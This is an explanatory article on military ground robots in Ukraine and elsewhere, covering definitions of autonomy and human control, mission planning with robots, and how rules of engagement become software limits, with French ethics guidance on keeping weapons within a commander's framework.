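# Military robots in mission planning and the human ability to take back control

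## What military robots do and who controls them

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft that carries out part of a military task. It may be armed or unarmed, and it may work by remote control or with some autonomy. Examples include tracked carriers that haul ammunition to a trench, aircraft that search for targets and boats that put other robots ashore. The commander is the officer who assigns the robot's mission, sets its limits and is responsible for it. The operator is the person who steers or supervises the robot during the mission. The commander and operator may be different people and may work in different places.

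Armies that take robots into the field are expected to include them in the mission plan and its rules on the use of force from the start, and to ensure that a commander can take back control when a robot proves unreliable. People state these demands in terms they use loosely, especially "autonomous" and "in the loop".

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector. By the regiment's own account, reported in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), the vehicle drove 93 percent of the way on its own and an operator took over for the other 1.4 kilometres.

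A person steered the robot by remote control for those 1.4 kilometres, and the robot carried out each command. If a remote-controlled vehicle loses its connection, nobody is steering it.

An automated robot follows instructions that someone wrote beforehand, so no one has to steer it. Suppose the engineers had given the same vehicle a list of map points and only one rule for obstacles, which is to halt. It could drive the route unaided, but a fallen tree would end the trip.

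The system that the regiment tested does more than this. Before the mission, other equipment travels the route and scans the ground with lidar, a laser measuring technique, to build a 3D model of the terrain. During the drive, cameras pick out the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software works out each manoeuvre. People have already chosen the destination and the load, and the operator can still change the route or set the speed for a given stretch. This is autonomous mode, in which a robot chooses its own actions within set limits, without a command for each one.

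Researchers disagree about where automation stops and autonomy begins. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) compares several definitions, and the strictest comes from the human-factors researcher David Kaber. For him, an autonomous agent must be able to keep functioning in its environment, perform without help, and set its own goals and strategy. A system that can do the first two but not the third is automated. By this definition the supply robot is automated, even though it can steer around craters. Kaber held in 2018 that no system was yet autonomous outside known and static surroundings. The lidar survey before the drive fits his point, since it makes the surroundings known.

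The US Defense Department defines autonomy much more broadly. Its directive on autonomy in weapons defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Guns that defend ships at close range, such as the Phalanx, meet this definition with 1970s technology and no AI. The crew sets limits for the speed and angle of incoming objects and switches the gun on, and the gun then tracks and fires at any object within those limits. The US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a stop button can still count as autonomous. NATO defines autonomy as functioning "without outside intervention" within programmed parameters, which makes it much less clear whether a weapon with an override qualifies.

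Schraagen proposes the term "bounded autonomy", meaning that people set the machine's task and constraints, and the machine has some freedom in carrying out the task. He adds that commanders would not accept a weapon able to rewrite its own rules because it would be too unpredictable, so the strict definition of autonomy describes something armies would not want. Bounded autonomy seems more useful for understanding who controls a robot, because it directs attention to the limits and the people who set them.

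### In, on and off the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses something, selects a response and acts. A human in the loop must approve each critical action. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the system does not wait for approval. A human off the loop (some writers say "out of the loop") cannot intervene once the robot is launched.

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea. The robot, which had a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting, rolled ashore and engaged targets. Such a robot could be set up with three levels of human control. If the software marks a target and the gun fires only after the operator confirms, the operator is in the loop. If the gun fires at whatever matches its criteria while the operator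 watches and can stop it, the operator is on the loop. If nobody can communicate with the robot after it lands, everyone is off the loop.

These labels fit single functions better than whole machines, because an operator can be on the loop for a robot's driving and in the loop for its gun. The commander of the battalion that ran the Kharkiv supply robot described to Militarnyi a shift from remote control to supervision on the loop. With the new software, the commander said, the operator becomes a dispatcher rather than a driver, steps in only when necessary, and may one day watch over several vehicles at once.

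Politicians, officers and engineers commonly ask for a commander "in the loop" who can take back control. In the stricter usage, this commander is "on the loop", because control can be taken back only from a robot that has been acting without approval for each step. A commander in the loop has to approve every step and can stop the robot by withholding the next approval. If the commander is distracted, a robot with a human in the loop does not take the critical action, whereas one with a human on the loop carries on.

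### Plans, rules and the chain of command

A mission plan states the purpose of an operation and who does what, where and when. Even a small task can need detailed planning. A member of a Ukrainian ground-robot unit told Kyiv Post that evacuating a single wounded soldier by robot typically means coordinating half a dozen or more parts of the brigade, including the ground and air drone teams, the troops at the front, the security troops in the rear, the point where medics stabilise casualties, and the hospital with its ambulances. The robot's drive is one part of the plan, and other people's movements depend on it.

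Rules of engagement are military directives that state when, where, how and against whom soldiers may use force. They also state what soldiers may do on their own authority and what needs an order from above. Commanders write them for particular circumstances, so they are narrower than the law of armed conflict, which binds every army in every operation. An act can therefore be lawful and still break a mission's rules of engagement.

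Humans exercise much of their control over a military robot before it starts operating. The robot is at the bottom of the chain of command, the line of authority along which orders pass down and reports pass up. In Schraagen's description, the commander orders a task, software may help draft the plan, and the commander adjusts or approves the plan before it goes to the robot.

### De Boisboissel's two demands

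Gérard de Boisboissel, a French researcher on military robotics, set out both demands in a chapter of *Managing Future Challenges for Safety* (2022), a book on industrial risk edited by Hervé Laroche, Corinne Bieder and Jesús Villena-López.

He says leaders must include the machines in their tactical reasoning from start to finish when they prepare a mission. They must also define the robot's own rules of engagement, meaning the conditions for activating it and the constraints it has to respect, and limit its activation in time and space. Together with the goal, these rules and limits form an employment framework for one mission of one robot.

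He wants leaders to be able to regain command of a robot at any time and, if necessary, take it out of the autonomous mode they authorised. He argues that soldiers do not use equipment they cannot control, and that a machine that follows its own objectives or breaks out of its framework does not help a commander. It must accept orders and counter-orders and report back like any other part of the force. He also argues that humans must keep control because only they can bear responsibility. "At any time" covers malfunctions, but also cases where the robot is working as intended and the commander has new information or simply a new order.

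De Boisboissel spreads the duties that follow over three levels of responsibility.

He begins with designers, asking them to take a precautionary approach to the algorithms and to restrict the machine to the purpose and environment they built it for. Any autonomy must be limited in space and time. Designers must also make it possible to neutralise the machine remotely if people lose control of it, or from within if its software detects an unexpected and potentially dangerous situation. They should also keep it possible for the operator to be "in the loop", a phrase he uses in the common, looser sense.

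Leaders must ensure that people and machines train together until they form a single military unit. Leaders are also responsible for planning and for writing the robot's rules of engagement.

De Boisboissel says that before activating a system, operators must ask whether using it is appropriate and, if it carries weapons, whether an armed response would be proportionate. He gives them this duty because they have the closest view of the situation. He argues that the probabilities a machine can calculate do not capture the complexity of a battlefield.

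The scheme gives the leader the right to take back control, but the operator is most likely to notice when this is needed. An army that adopts both demands still has to decide whether the operator may act alone or must wait for an order.

De Boisboissel considers lethal autonomous weapons justifiable against saturation attacks, in air or naval combat, and in zones where no humans may be present, but always within limits of time and space. Even then, he wants an operator to control them, and he calls such weapons "semi-autonomous". The US Defense Department uses the term differently, for weapons that engage only the targets an operator has selected.

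### What robots do in Ukraine

The largest body of experience comes from Ukraine, mostly from using robots for transport. Bidochko writes that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026. Use has kept growing since. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Use is growing because of small explosive drones that pilots fly through video headsets. So many of these drones now search for targets along the front that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring supplies up or carry the wounded back.

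Farrell describes the vast majority of missions as simple supply runs. Robots also evacuate casualties, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. The best figure for combat's share comes from one formation, the 3rd Assault Brigade, where Bidochko puts it at 2 percent of ground-robot tasks, and supply and evacuation at roughly 95 percent. The national total cannot confirm that share, because it probably leaves combat out. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives monthly figures for supply and evacuation only, which add up to about 86,000 missions by the end of July and another 25,143 in August. Those missions alone would therefore have passed 100,000 around 20 August. The count also comes from a system that gives units points to spend on equipment for each successful mission, so it shows how much work the robots complete but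 little about how often they fail.

Ground robots fail fairly often. One brigade reported losing two to five a day in late 2025, according to a manufacturer whom Bidochko cites. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to rescue a soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. A seventh completed the 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive.

In June, Breaking Defense (2026) noted that combat use is rarer but growing. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) describes a December 2024 assault in which Khartiia, the formation behind the Kharkiv supply robot, attacked Russian positions with uncrewed systems alone. Yet Khartiia, too, reports that supply remains the robots' main role. In a later Ukrainian offensive near Lyman, robots did the mine clearing and destroyed bunkers, but the army still needed troops in vehicles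 to occupy the area and keep it, according to *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026).

Russia also uses ground robots. Bidochko counts at least 32 models, at least 20 of which have been confirmed in combat. The number in service is hard to judge because even Ukraine's own counts of the robots it has hit disagree. In *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, Vivdych (2026) compares that figure with the General Staff's separate count of only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022.

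Very little of this activity is autonomous. Bidochko writes that most systems called autonomous follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. She cites an estimate by the chief executive of Ark Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, that at most 1 percent of the systems in combat use are truly autonomous. The estimate is one manufacturer's judgement, depends on what "truly" means, and appears to be about a year old. It seems to come from Business Insider's *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped* (2025), an interview in which the same executive said that defence forces "want a hundred percent reliability and the AI is just not there".

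Aerial drones have gone further, at least in navigation. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. That is a strong incentive to automate at least the flying. Humans still make every decision to attack, according to a CSIS finding reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. "Every" may be too strong, since Schraagen cites a 2023 report in *New Scientist* that Ukrainian drones had already attacked military objects in autonomous mode.

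On the ground, one person usually still steers one robot. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through exposed terrain, and at a typical top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, a single mission can require hours of uninterrupted control. Bidochko notes that each additional drone generally needs another operator, so large fleets will need software that lets one person supervise several robots.

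## Planning a mission with robots from the start

Suppose a commander finishes a plan for soldiers and then assigns a robot one part of it, such as a supply run that four people would have made on foot. The footpath crosses a ditch that a person can jump but a tracked carrier cannot cross. A ridge blocks the radio signal, a neighbouring unit turns on its jammer at the hour of the run, and nobody at the far end is free to unload. A planner who had planned for the robot from the start could have changed the route and time, and asked the neighbouring unit to leave one frequency clear.

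In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade with the call sign "Shuhai" said that planning for soldiers means allowing for combat stress, shock and other psychological effects. When only drone operators take part, he said, planners have to pay much more attention to communications and terrain.

Adding robots late also leaves the commander fewer options, because a planner who has only soldiers in mind may already have ruled out tasks that would kill too many of them. Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, a Ukrainian unit that uses ground robots only for combat. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), he says that destroying a dugout and the infantry inside would require up to eight people, and that his unit sends two explosive robots instead.

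### The Khartiia assault

Khartiia's all-robot assault of December 2024 is an unusually detailed example of this kind of planning. According to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), the brigade commander asked several units whether they could organise a drone-only assault within a week. The brigade wanted to destroy fortifications, make the Russians regroup, open the way for a further advance and test how well its command centre could coordinate the crews.

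In *Ukraine carries out first fully robotic operation at frontline* (Mostavlyuk, 2024), the brigade's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, says explosive ground robots were meant to destroy shelters and obstacles, while robots with machine guns were there mainly to draw fire. Other ground robots laid and cleared mines. Small explosive drones, heavy bomber drones and surveillance drones flew overhead. The attack lasted an hour or two. One explosive robot reached its target in dense forest, and the blast also cleared enough trees for the drones to see the whole position.

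Boyer, a US Army analyst, dates the start of planning to July 2024, whereas The Counteroffensive's sources describe a week's notice. Both may be right, because Boyer's planning period includes maintenance, training and the study of terrain and jamming, which a brigade can begin long before it has a date or a target. Boyer also lists AI targeting aids among the preparations, but cites a general report on Ukrainian drones as evidence. Since The Counteroffensive describes a human pilot for every drone, it is unclear how much AI the assault used.

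Boyer counts more than 50 uncrewed systems, while an officer who advised the units told The Counteroffensive that they launched around 30. The lower figure may leave out surveillance drones, since the same article mentions dozens of them. The brigade has declined to give an exact number. Boyer places the assault near Hlyboke, while The Counteroffensive places it near the neighbouring village of Lyptsi.

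Mud did more damage to the robots than the Russians did. Boyer writes that the brigade lost two systems to mud. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, a sergeant from the robot platoon said that an explosive robot got stuck on its way to the target and a gun robot got stuck on its way back, but that the Russians destroyed neither. The Counteroffensive mentions only one stuck robot, which the brigade later recovered.

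Soldiers still had to take and hold the position. The Counteroffensive reports that the infantry moved in right after the ground robots had finished, while Hnidyi, reporting for Reuters, describes an infantry assault that "came later". The difference matters to a planner because infantry who must arrive within minutes have to be scheduled together with the robots.

Nearly all these details come from the brigade's own officers, and Reuters could not verify the claim that this was the first machine-only ground assault of the war. Surprise probably helped a good deal, since the Russians were used to attacks from the air but not to ground robots that fired at them and exploded. Dehtiarov told Reuters that any such advantage lasts a few months at most. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated a much larger ground-robot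 attack in November 2026.

### From the task to the route

Planning starts with the task, which the commander can state as an effect without mentioning robots. In the autumn of 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps used ground robots in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive that had retaken 176 square kilometres by early October. An officer told Zoria (2026) that the corps commander set the task of disrupting Russian command and communications. Brigade and corps intelligence then identified the areas to strike. The choice of targets may have mattered more than the robots, as Zoria's title, *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots*, suggests.

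The commander also has to define success at this stage, along with the limits and rules on force that will later become the robot's settings. Khartiia set a strict standard that every drone should reach and hit its target. The assault fell slightly short because one explosive robot got stuck in the mud on the way, but the brigade still counted the operation a success.

Planners then study the terrain. Shuhai warned that pits, craters and trenches can be dangerous for ground robots. His team worked from high-resolution images and orthophoto maps, which are aerial photographs corrected to the scale of a map. The maps needed updating almost daily because a single rainstorm could change the ground. Knowing the vehicle matters just as much. Bidochko notes that robots that do well on test ranges often first meet their hardest terrain in combat, and that a vehicle suited to a town may fail in dense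 woodland. NC13 can avoid much of the drive by having bomber drones drop explosive ground robots close to their targets.

The planners then look at the radio spectrum. An operator who steers by camera needs a link that carries commands out and video back over the whole distance, despite enemy jamming. Early Ukrainian ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, far shorter than today's supply routes. Bidochko writes that units now switch among radio, the Starlink satellite network, fibre-optic cable and relay drones according to distance, terrain and jamming. None of these suits every mission. Starlink, for example, often lacks the capacity to carry continuous video from an armed ground robot, even without jamming.

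Dozens of friendly machines in a small area can also drown out one another's signals. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*, Dehtiarov called frequency management critical to the assault. The Counteroffensive reports that Khartiia lost no drones to Russian jamming and credits careful planning. The brigade still concluded afterwards that it needed to manage drone communications better.

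The planners can draw a route only now, because it has to be passable for the vehicle and within range of the link. The shortest route may run through a hollow where the signal drops, and the one with the best signal may run along a ridge in full view of the enemy. Khartiia set checkpoints along its routes, which let a commander see whether a robot is late and hold back anyone waiting for it.

### Energy and crews

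Battery life depends heavily on speed. The Ratel S, a small Ukrainian robot that carries explosives, can run for 40 to 50 minutes at average speed or up to two hours at a slower one, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. A planner who combines the two-hour running time with the average speed will therefore overestimate how far the robot can go.

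Top speed is a poor guide to travel time as well. In March 2026 a robot evacuated a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk over a route of about 12 kilometres each way. The mission took 12 hours, an average of about 2 kilometres an hour, compared with a usual top speed of 15. On the way, a drone hit the robot and the crew briefly lost contact with it. Planners need speeds that units have measured on similar terrain, which is partly why Khartiia timed its robots over different surfaces at a training ground.

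Missions with uncrewed robots also need many people. The Khartiia assault involved just under 100 soldiers, including pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff. That is about three soldiers per drone, using the lower count of about 30 drones. The US Army's first experimental robot platoon had 18 people. In its nine-person ground section, one soldier drove each armed robot and a team leader fired its gun (Young and Winstead, *Human-Machine Integration*, 2025). Infantry soldiers became proficient with all the platoon's equipment in a week and could troubleshoot it after about two weeks.

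The plan has to specify where these people will be. Ground-robot crews in Khartiia usually work at least two kilometres away to avoid enemy drones, one of its pilots told Reuters. During the assault, the brigade dispersed its crews, who followed the battle on a shared video feed. Dispersal makes it harder for the enemy to hit several crews at once, but the crews then depend on communications to coordinate with one another as well as to control their machines.

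### Coordination and rehearsal

Robots, aircraft and soldiers move at different speeds, and the plan has to keep them in the right order. The US platoon used three lines, with aerial drones in front, ground robots behind them and soldiers at the back, so that the enemy would meet a machine first. In the exercises, however, soldiers from the lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the robots had drawn the enemy's fire. The machines worked properly, but the riflemen needed clearer instructions in the plan on when to start shooting, and practice in waiting.

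The plan also needs to cover aircraft. Young and Winstead recommend assigning drones set altitudes and times so they do not collide with crewed aircraft. In the Khartiia assault, according to Boyer, small drones supplied targeting information to the ground robots while larger ones relayed communications. A ground robot may therefore have to wait if its relay drone is late. Khartiia listed better coordination between ground robots and drones among its lessons.

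Many of these problems first show up in rehearsal. Khartiia simulated routes and actions with physical mock-ups and virtual models, and rehearsed the assault three times. The planning team began with five to seven people and grew once the rehearsals started. The staff finalised the detailed plan only after the tests at the training ground, so they used the rehearsals to develop the plan as well as to teach it.

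The US platoon trained in stages. Soldiers first learned the equipment with help from the manufacturers' staff. Leaders then walked through tactical problems without troops to understand how robots changed the tempo of an attack. Finally, the platoon trained with other units against an opposing force that could act freely. The early shooting suggests that this last stage matters most for joint work, because a robot crew rehearsing alone would not discover that the riflemen behind it fire too soon.

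### Recovery and fallback

When a robot gets stuck, the commander must decide whether to send a team to recover it, exposing people to the danger the robot was meant to keep them out of. If the robot carries explosives, a hit on it could kill the team or destroy other robots nearby. It is easier to decide before the mission how far out the unit will attempt a recovery, who may order one, and when to abandon or destroy the robot instead.

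Another robot could do the towing. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Army was looking for an autonomous ground vehicle that could bring broken equipment out of combat zones. Until such vehicles are common, the recovery plan may simply be to keep a second robot and its crew ready at the starting point.

The plan includes a fallback for the task assigned to the robot. If a supply robot breaks down, the position still needs ammunition, so the plan should name another way to deliver it, such as a second robot, a heavy drone or a team on foot. Sometimes the right fallback is to cancel the task. Planners also decide in advance what the robot will do if it loses its connection. Khartiia had several explosive robots and bomber drones in the same attack, so the operation could continue when one robot got stuck.

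### A supply run in numbers

The following invented figures show how these decisions affect one another. A unit wants to send ammunition to a position 10 kilometres away by the best route. Loaded, its robot averages 5 kilometres an hour and uses 5 percent of its battery per kilometre. Empty, it averages 7.5 kilometres an hour and uses 3 percent. Unloading takes 20 minutes, and other units have agreed to keep the route free for four hours. The unit also wants to keep 25 percent of the battery in reserve, so that a stuck robot can try to free itself or keep its radio and cameras running until help arrives.

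The trip out takes 50 percent of the robot's battery and the trip back takes 30 percent, so the robot should return with 20 percent left. The plan is not feasible because the reserve is 25 percent.

One remedy is to unload the robot from its truck a kilometre closer to the front. The run then needs 97 percent and just fits, but the truck and its crew must drive a kilometre further into danger. Driving the robot faster increases the shortfall. If the loaded robot drives at 7.5 kilometres an hour and its consumption rises to 7 percent per kilometre, the run needs 115 percent.

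| Plan | Battery out | Battery back | Reserve | Total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km, loaded at 5 km/h | 50% | 30% | 25% | 105% | 3 h 40 min |
| 9 km, loaded at 5 km/h | 45% | 27% | 25% | 97% | 3 h 20 min |
| 9 km, loaded at 7.5 km/h | 63% | 27% | 25% | 115% | 2 h 44 min |

The planner still has to check that the second plan keeps the robot in radio contact. Suppose the operator's signal covers the first 6 kilometres, and a relay drone has to cover the other 3. The robot spends 80 minutes on that stretch, with 36 minutes going out, 20 minutes unloading and 24 minutes coming back. If a relay drone can stay in place for 40 minutes, two flights would cover exactly that time, so a careful planner would ask for three to allow for delays.

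The time needed to recover a stuck robot also limits the mission. A second robot waits at the start. If the first gets stuck, the second drives out empty, takes 30 minutes to free it and tows it back at 5 kilometres an hour. Suppose the first robot gets stuck 6.5 kilometres out, after driving for 1 hour 18 minutes. The second needs 52 minutes to reach it, and after the 30 minutes of work, the tow takes another 1 hour 18 minutes. They are back 3 hours 58 minutes after the first robot set out, just before the route closes. The unit therefore has to decide before the start what to do if a robot gets stuck further out, or on its way back, when less time is left.

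### Planning and tracking missions in Delta

Ukraine does much of this coordination in Delta, a battlefield-management system that gives units a shared digital map. Its Mission Control module began as a tool for aerial drone crews. Commanders use it to assign tasks and areas of responsibility and to plan the crews' routes. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* reports that they can also coordinate drone flights with electronic warfare and air defence units. This helps prevent a neighbouring unit's jammer from disrupting the drones, provided that unit enters its plans too. According to *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the module also reduces the risk of friendly fire.

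ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reported in January that units could now also plan supply and evacuation missions for ground robots in Delta. After a mission, someone verifies the result, and the system generates a report and calculates the unit's equipment points. In two weeks of December, 82 units joined and recorded 4,300 verified supply missions. Evacuating one wounded person earns 70 to 120 points, depending on the difficulty, according to *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

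The points partly explain why so many units joined so quickly. But because units earn points only for successful missions, the log may leave out robots that turned back or broke down on the way. A planner who uses it to choose the next day's route could then mistake a bad route for a good one.

Delta can handle mixed fleets, at least in exercises. UNITED24 Media reported that Ukrainian forces used it to coordinate more than 50 air, ground, surface and underwater vehicles at NATO's REPMUS exercise in Portugal in 2024.

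### US Army trials and doctrine

The US Army was working on planning for mixed teams of soldiers and robots well before the war in Ukraine made it urgent. *Army Futures Leveraging Mission Command for Effective Soldier, Robot Teams* (Lafontaine, 2019) describes a programme called Command of Robotic Systems. Its researchers ran planning exercises for four reconnaissance scenarios with two sergeants who had long scouting experience, to learn which parts of the work mattered most. The team concentrated on showing soldiers communications coverage, terrain, enemy positions and urgent alerts, much the same information that Khartiia later had to assemble for its routes. With only two participants, the exercises could suggest what to build but could not show whether it would work.

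In recent trials, soldiers have done more of the planning themselves. Engineers and paratroopers planned and ran 15 missions with two autonomous vehicles made by Overland AI, according to Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Tactical Vehicles Deployed for Live Mission Trials*. They used the same software to plan the missions and to change them on the move. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Uses Ground Robots and Combat Vehicles* (2026) reported that US paratroopers and Moroccan forces practised a counterattack with ground robots and combat vehicles in May 2026.

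Revised US Army doctrine now tells units to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*. A commander who follows this has to think about robots early, because whatever meets the enemy first shapes the rest of the plan. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* reports that the Army has also been finalising a manual on the tactical use of small drones. Bidochko judges that battlefield successes with ground robots are well ahead of any standard tactics for using them at scale.

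### Planning for a fast battle

An officer might reasonably object that all this preparation takes too long when the enemy has broken through and a unit has less than a day to respond. Khartiia spent days planning an attack that lasted an hour or two. Janes reported that a US engineer brigade began rehearsing on 1 October for a demonstration of autonomous mine clearing at the end of the month.

Units can do most of the preparation before they know the task. While the front is quiet, they can survey routes, train crews, divide up frequencies, measure battery use and agree on rules for recovery. When the order comes, the planner picks a prepared route and fills in the time, the load and the people at the destination. Armies already prepare soldiers this way, with battle drills for common situations. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Doctrine Proposal* suggests fitting small drones into the infantry's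 existing drills and organising their crews like a mortar section, which riflemen already know how to call on.

Ukrainian practice suggests that this works for routine missions. Units ran about 1,000 ground-robot missions a day in October 2026, which would hardly have been possible if each had needed its own week of planning. Even NC13, which does only combat work, carried out more than 60 assaults and special operations, plus 103 sabotage missions, in nine months, or about four missions a week.

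Command arrangements can save time too. Under mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. Officers in the Third Army Corps told Bidochko that robots had reduced paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out the commander's intent. With a shared live picture, the officer running the battle could coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval through the hierarchy.

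Bidochko finds that ground robots do best on repeatable missions with known routes, while fast-changing assaults demand better communications and more autonomy. A prepared route may be useless after a night of rain, and if a unit uses it too often, the enemy will learn where to wait. A commander who is short of time can still leave the robots out, or use them only for the parts of the plan that the unit has already practised.

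## Turning rules of engagement into settings for a robot

A soldier at a bridge might receive this order: "Between 22:00 and 05:00, stop any vehicle that approaches. Fire only if it ignores a warning and the company commander agrees." The soldier can follow it straight away, because training and common sense fill the gaps. An ambulance is a vehicle, but the soldier would probably treat it differently from a truck. A driver who did not hear the warning has not ignored it in the sense the commander meant.

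A robot's software has only the rules and values people give it. Before a robot can guard a bridge, someone has to turn the order to guard it into limits that a program can check against a clock, a map and the robot's sensor readings.

### From a written rule to a limit in software

The bridge order contains most of the settings that such a mission needs.

| Setting | At the bridge | What the software checks |
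|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | The bridge and the last 200 metres of road | Whether the robot and the object are inside a boundary on the map |
| Time window | 22:00 to 05:00 | The clock |
| Class of object | Vehicles | The label that recognition software gives the object |
| Conditions of activation | The vehicle approaches and ignores a warning | Its speed and direction before and after the warning |
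| Actions that need approval | Firing | Whether the company commander's approval has arrived |
| Conditions for stopping | Missing from the order, but might include a vehicle turning back or a camera failing | Changes in the object's movement and faults in the robot |

The software repeats these checks continually and blocks an action if any of them fails. Designers can also make it block actions by default, so that the robot does nothing if someone forgets to enter a time window.

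Even simple settings for time and place need care. A program that checks for a time after 22:00 and before 05:00 on the same day will never find one. The robot's estimate of its own position may be several metres off, especially under jamming, so the boundary in the software should lie some way inside the real one. An armed robot needs a second boundary for where its shots may land, because a gun inside the permitted area can hit a house outside it.

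Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. The commander's order does not specify the lowest score at which the robot may treat an object as a vehicle, so someone has to choose it. A higher minimum makes the robot mistake fewer haystacks for trucks but miss more real vehicles.

"Ignores a warning" is even harder to define. A programmer might define it as failing to halve one's speed within ten seconds of a siren, but a driver who brakes late on an icy road would meet that definition. The scope of the approval also needs defining, because permission to fire at one truck must not carry over to the next.

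Whoever fills these gaps writes part of the rule, and that person may not be the officer who gave the order. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) place great responsibility on those who write rules of engagement for armed robots and on those who translate them for the machine. They note that badly worded or communicated rules have already contributed to needless deaths and violations of the laws of war, even when human soldiers were reading them.

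### Limits fixed at design and settings for one mission

Designers fix some of a robot's limits before an army receives it. If they trained its recognition software only on trucks and tanks, a commander cannot make it recognise boats by adding "boat" to a list. They may also build in a top speed, or a ban on firing at anything that displays a red cross. The commander chooses the area, hours and other values for each mission, within the range the designers allow.

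Limits set for a mission and limits built into the robot's design need different procedures. A commander may have to change a mission setting within minutes, whereas a change to the design affects every later mission and requires new tests.

The Defence Ethics Committee, 18 people who advise the French defence minister, made a similar distinction in the ministry's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021). The command may modify a robot's mission, but a change to its "field of employment" has to go through a regulated technical and operational process. In January 2025 the committee added, in the ministry's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, that every system using AI needs clearly defined use cases for which people have tested and approved it, and that these checks should be repeated when the system or its use changes.

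Moving the bridge robot to a similar bridge would be a new mission, while using it to guard a harbour would probably be a new field of employment. Keeping it at the same bridge into winter is harder to classify. An officer may see only a new date, but if the engineers never tested the robot in snow, it would be operating outside its tested conditions. Software could help by comparing a commander's settings with those conditions and rejecting any that fall outside them.

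If a robot keeps learning during a mission, its behaviour can change even though nobody has changed a setting. The committee therefore recommended using machine learning only offline, so that people keep control over the data and over changes to the system.

### Who may change the limits

The committee's 2021 opinion also distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. Such a weapon can also compute decisions to act without military command assessing the situation. The French government has renounced these weapons, and the committee agrees, arguing that they would break the chain of command and could not guarantee compliance with the law of armed conflict.

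Commanders first assess the situation. They may then, on their own responsibility, assign a partially autonomous weapon tasks such as identifying, classifying and engaging targets, within limits of space and time and under set conditions. The weapon must have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

The committee can therefore accept a weapon that selects a target and fires without human approval, provided that the weapon cannot change its own limits. The committee acknowledges that some of these weapons would count as autonomous under the definitions of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US directive.

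The line excludes very little that an army would want to buy. The committee notes that fully autonomous systems in this sense "do not yet exist", and that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person would have had to program that ability. Nor does the definition say how narrow the limits must be. A commander could give a weapon a whole province and a month, and it would still count as partially autonomous. Most of the practical control therefore has to come from the employment framework, which four of the committee's guidelines cover:

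- **G5:** The command must evaluate the consequences of a weapon's lethal actions. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission.
- **G6:** The command defines a framework for each mission. The weapon must never operate without one or be able to depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes.
- **G7:** In an urgent situation, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework.
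- **G8:** One weapon must not be able to give another a mission that departs from the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated it first.

Without G8, a robot confined to the bridge could send a second robot to places the first may not enter.

If enemy vehicles start crossing at a ford 500 metres upstream from the bridge, G7 allows the robot to raise the alarm but not to extend its own area to the ford. The vehicles may be across before an officer responds. A planner could reduce the delay by preparing a second framework for the ford in advance, so that the officer only has to activate it.

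The committee lets the command set the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context, so the framework itself should state whether the operator may cancel a mission alone.

Under the sixth guideline of the 2025 opinion, commanders and their delegates should also be able to raise or lower the level of automation for certain functions, depending on how they assess the situation. For example, the bridge robot might need approval before every warning while refugees are using the road, and give warnings by itself once they have gone. The committee also wants clear responsibilities for everyone involved, down to the annotators who label the training images. An annotator who labels tractors as military trucks in effect changes which objects the robot is allowed to stop.

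### Arkin's ethical governor

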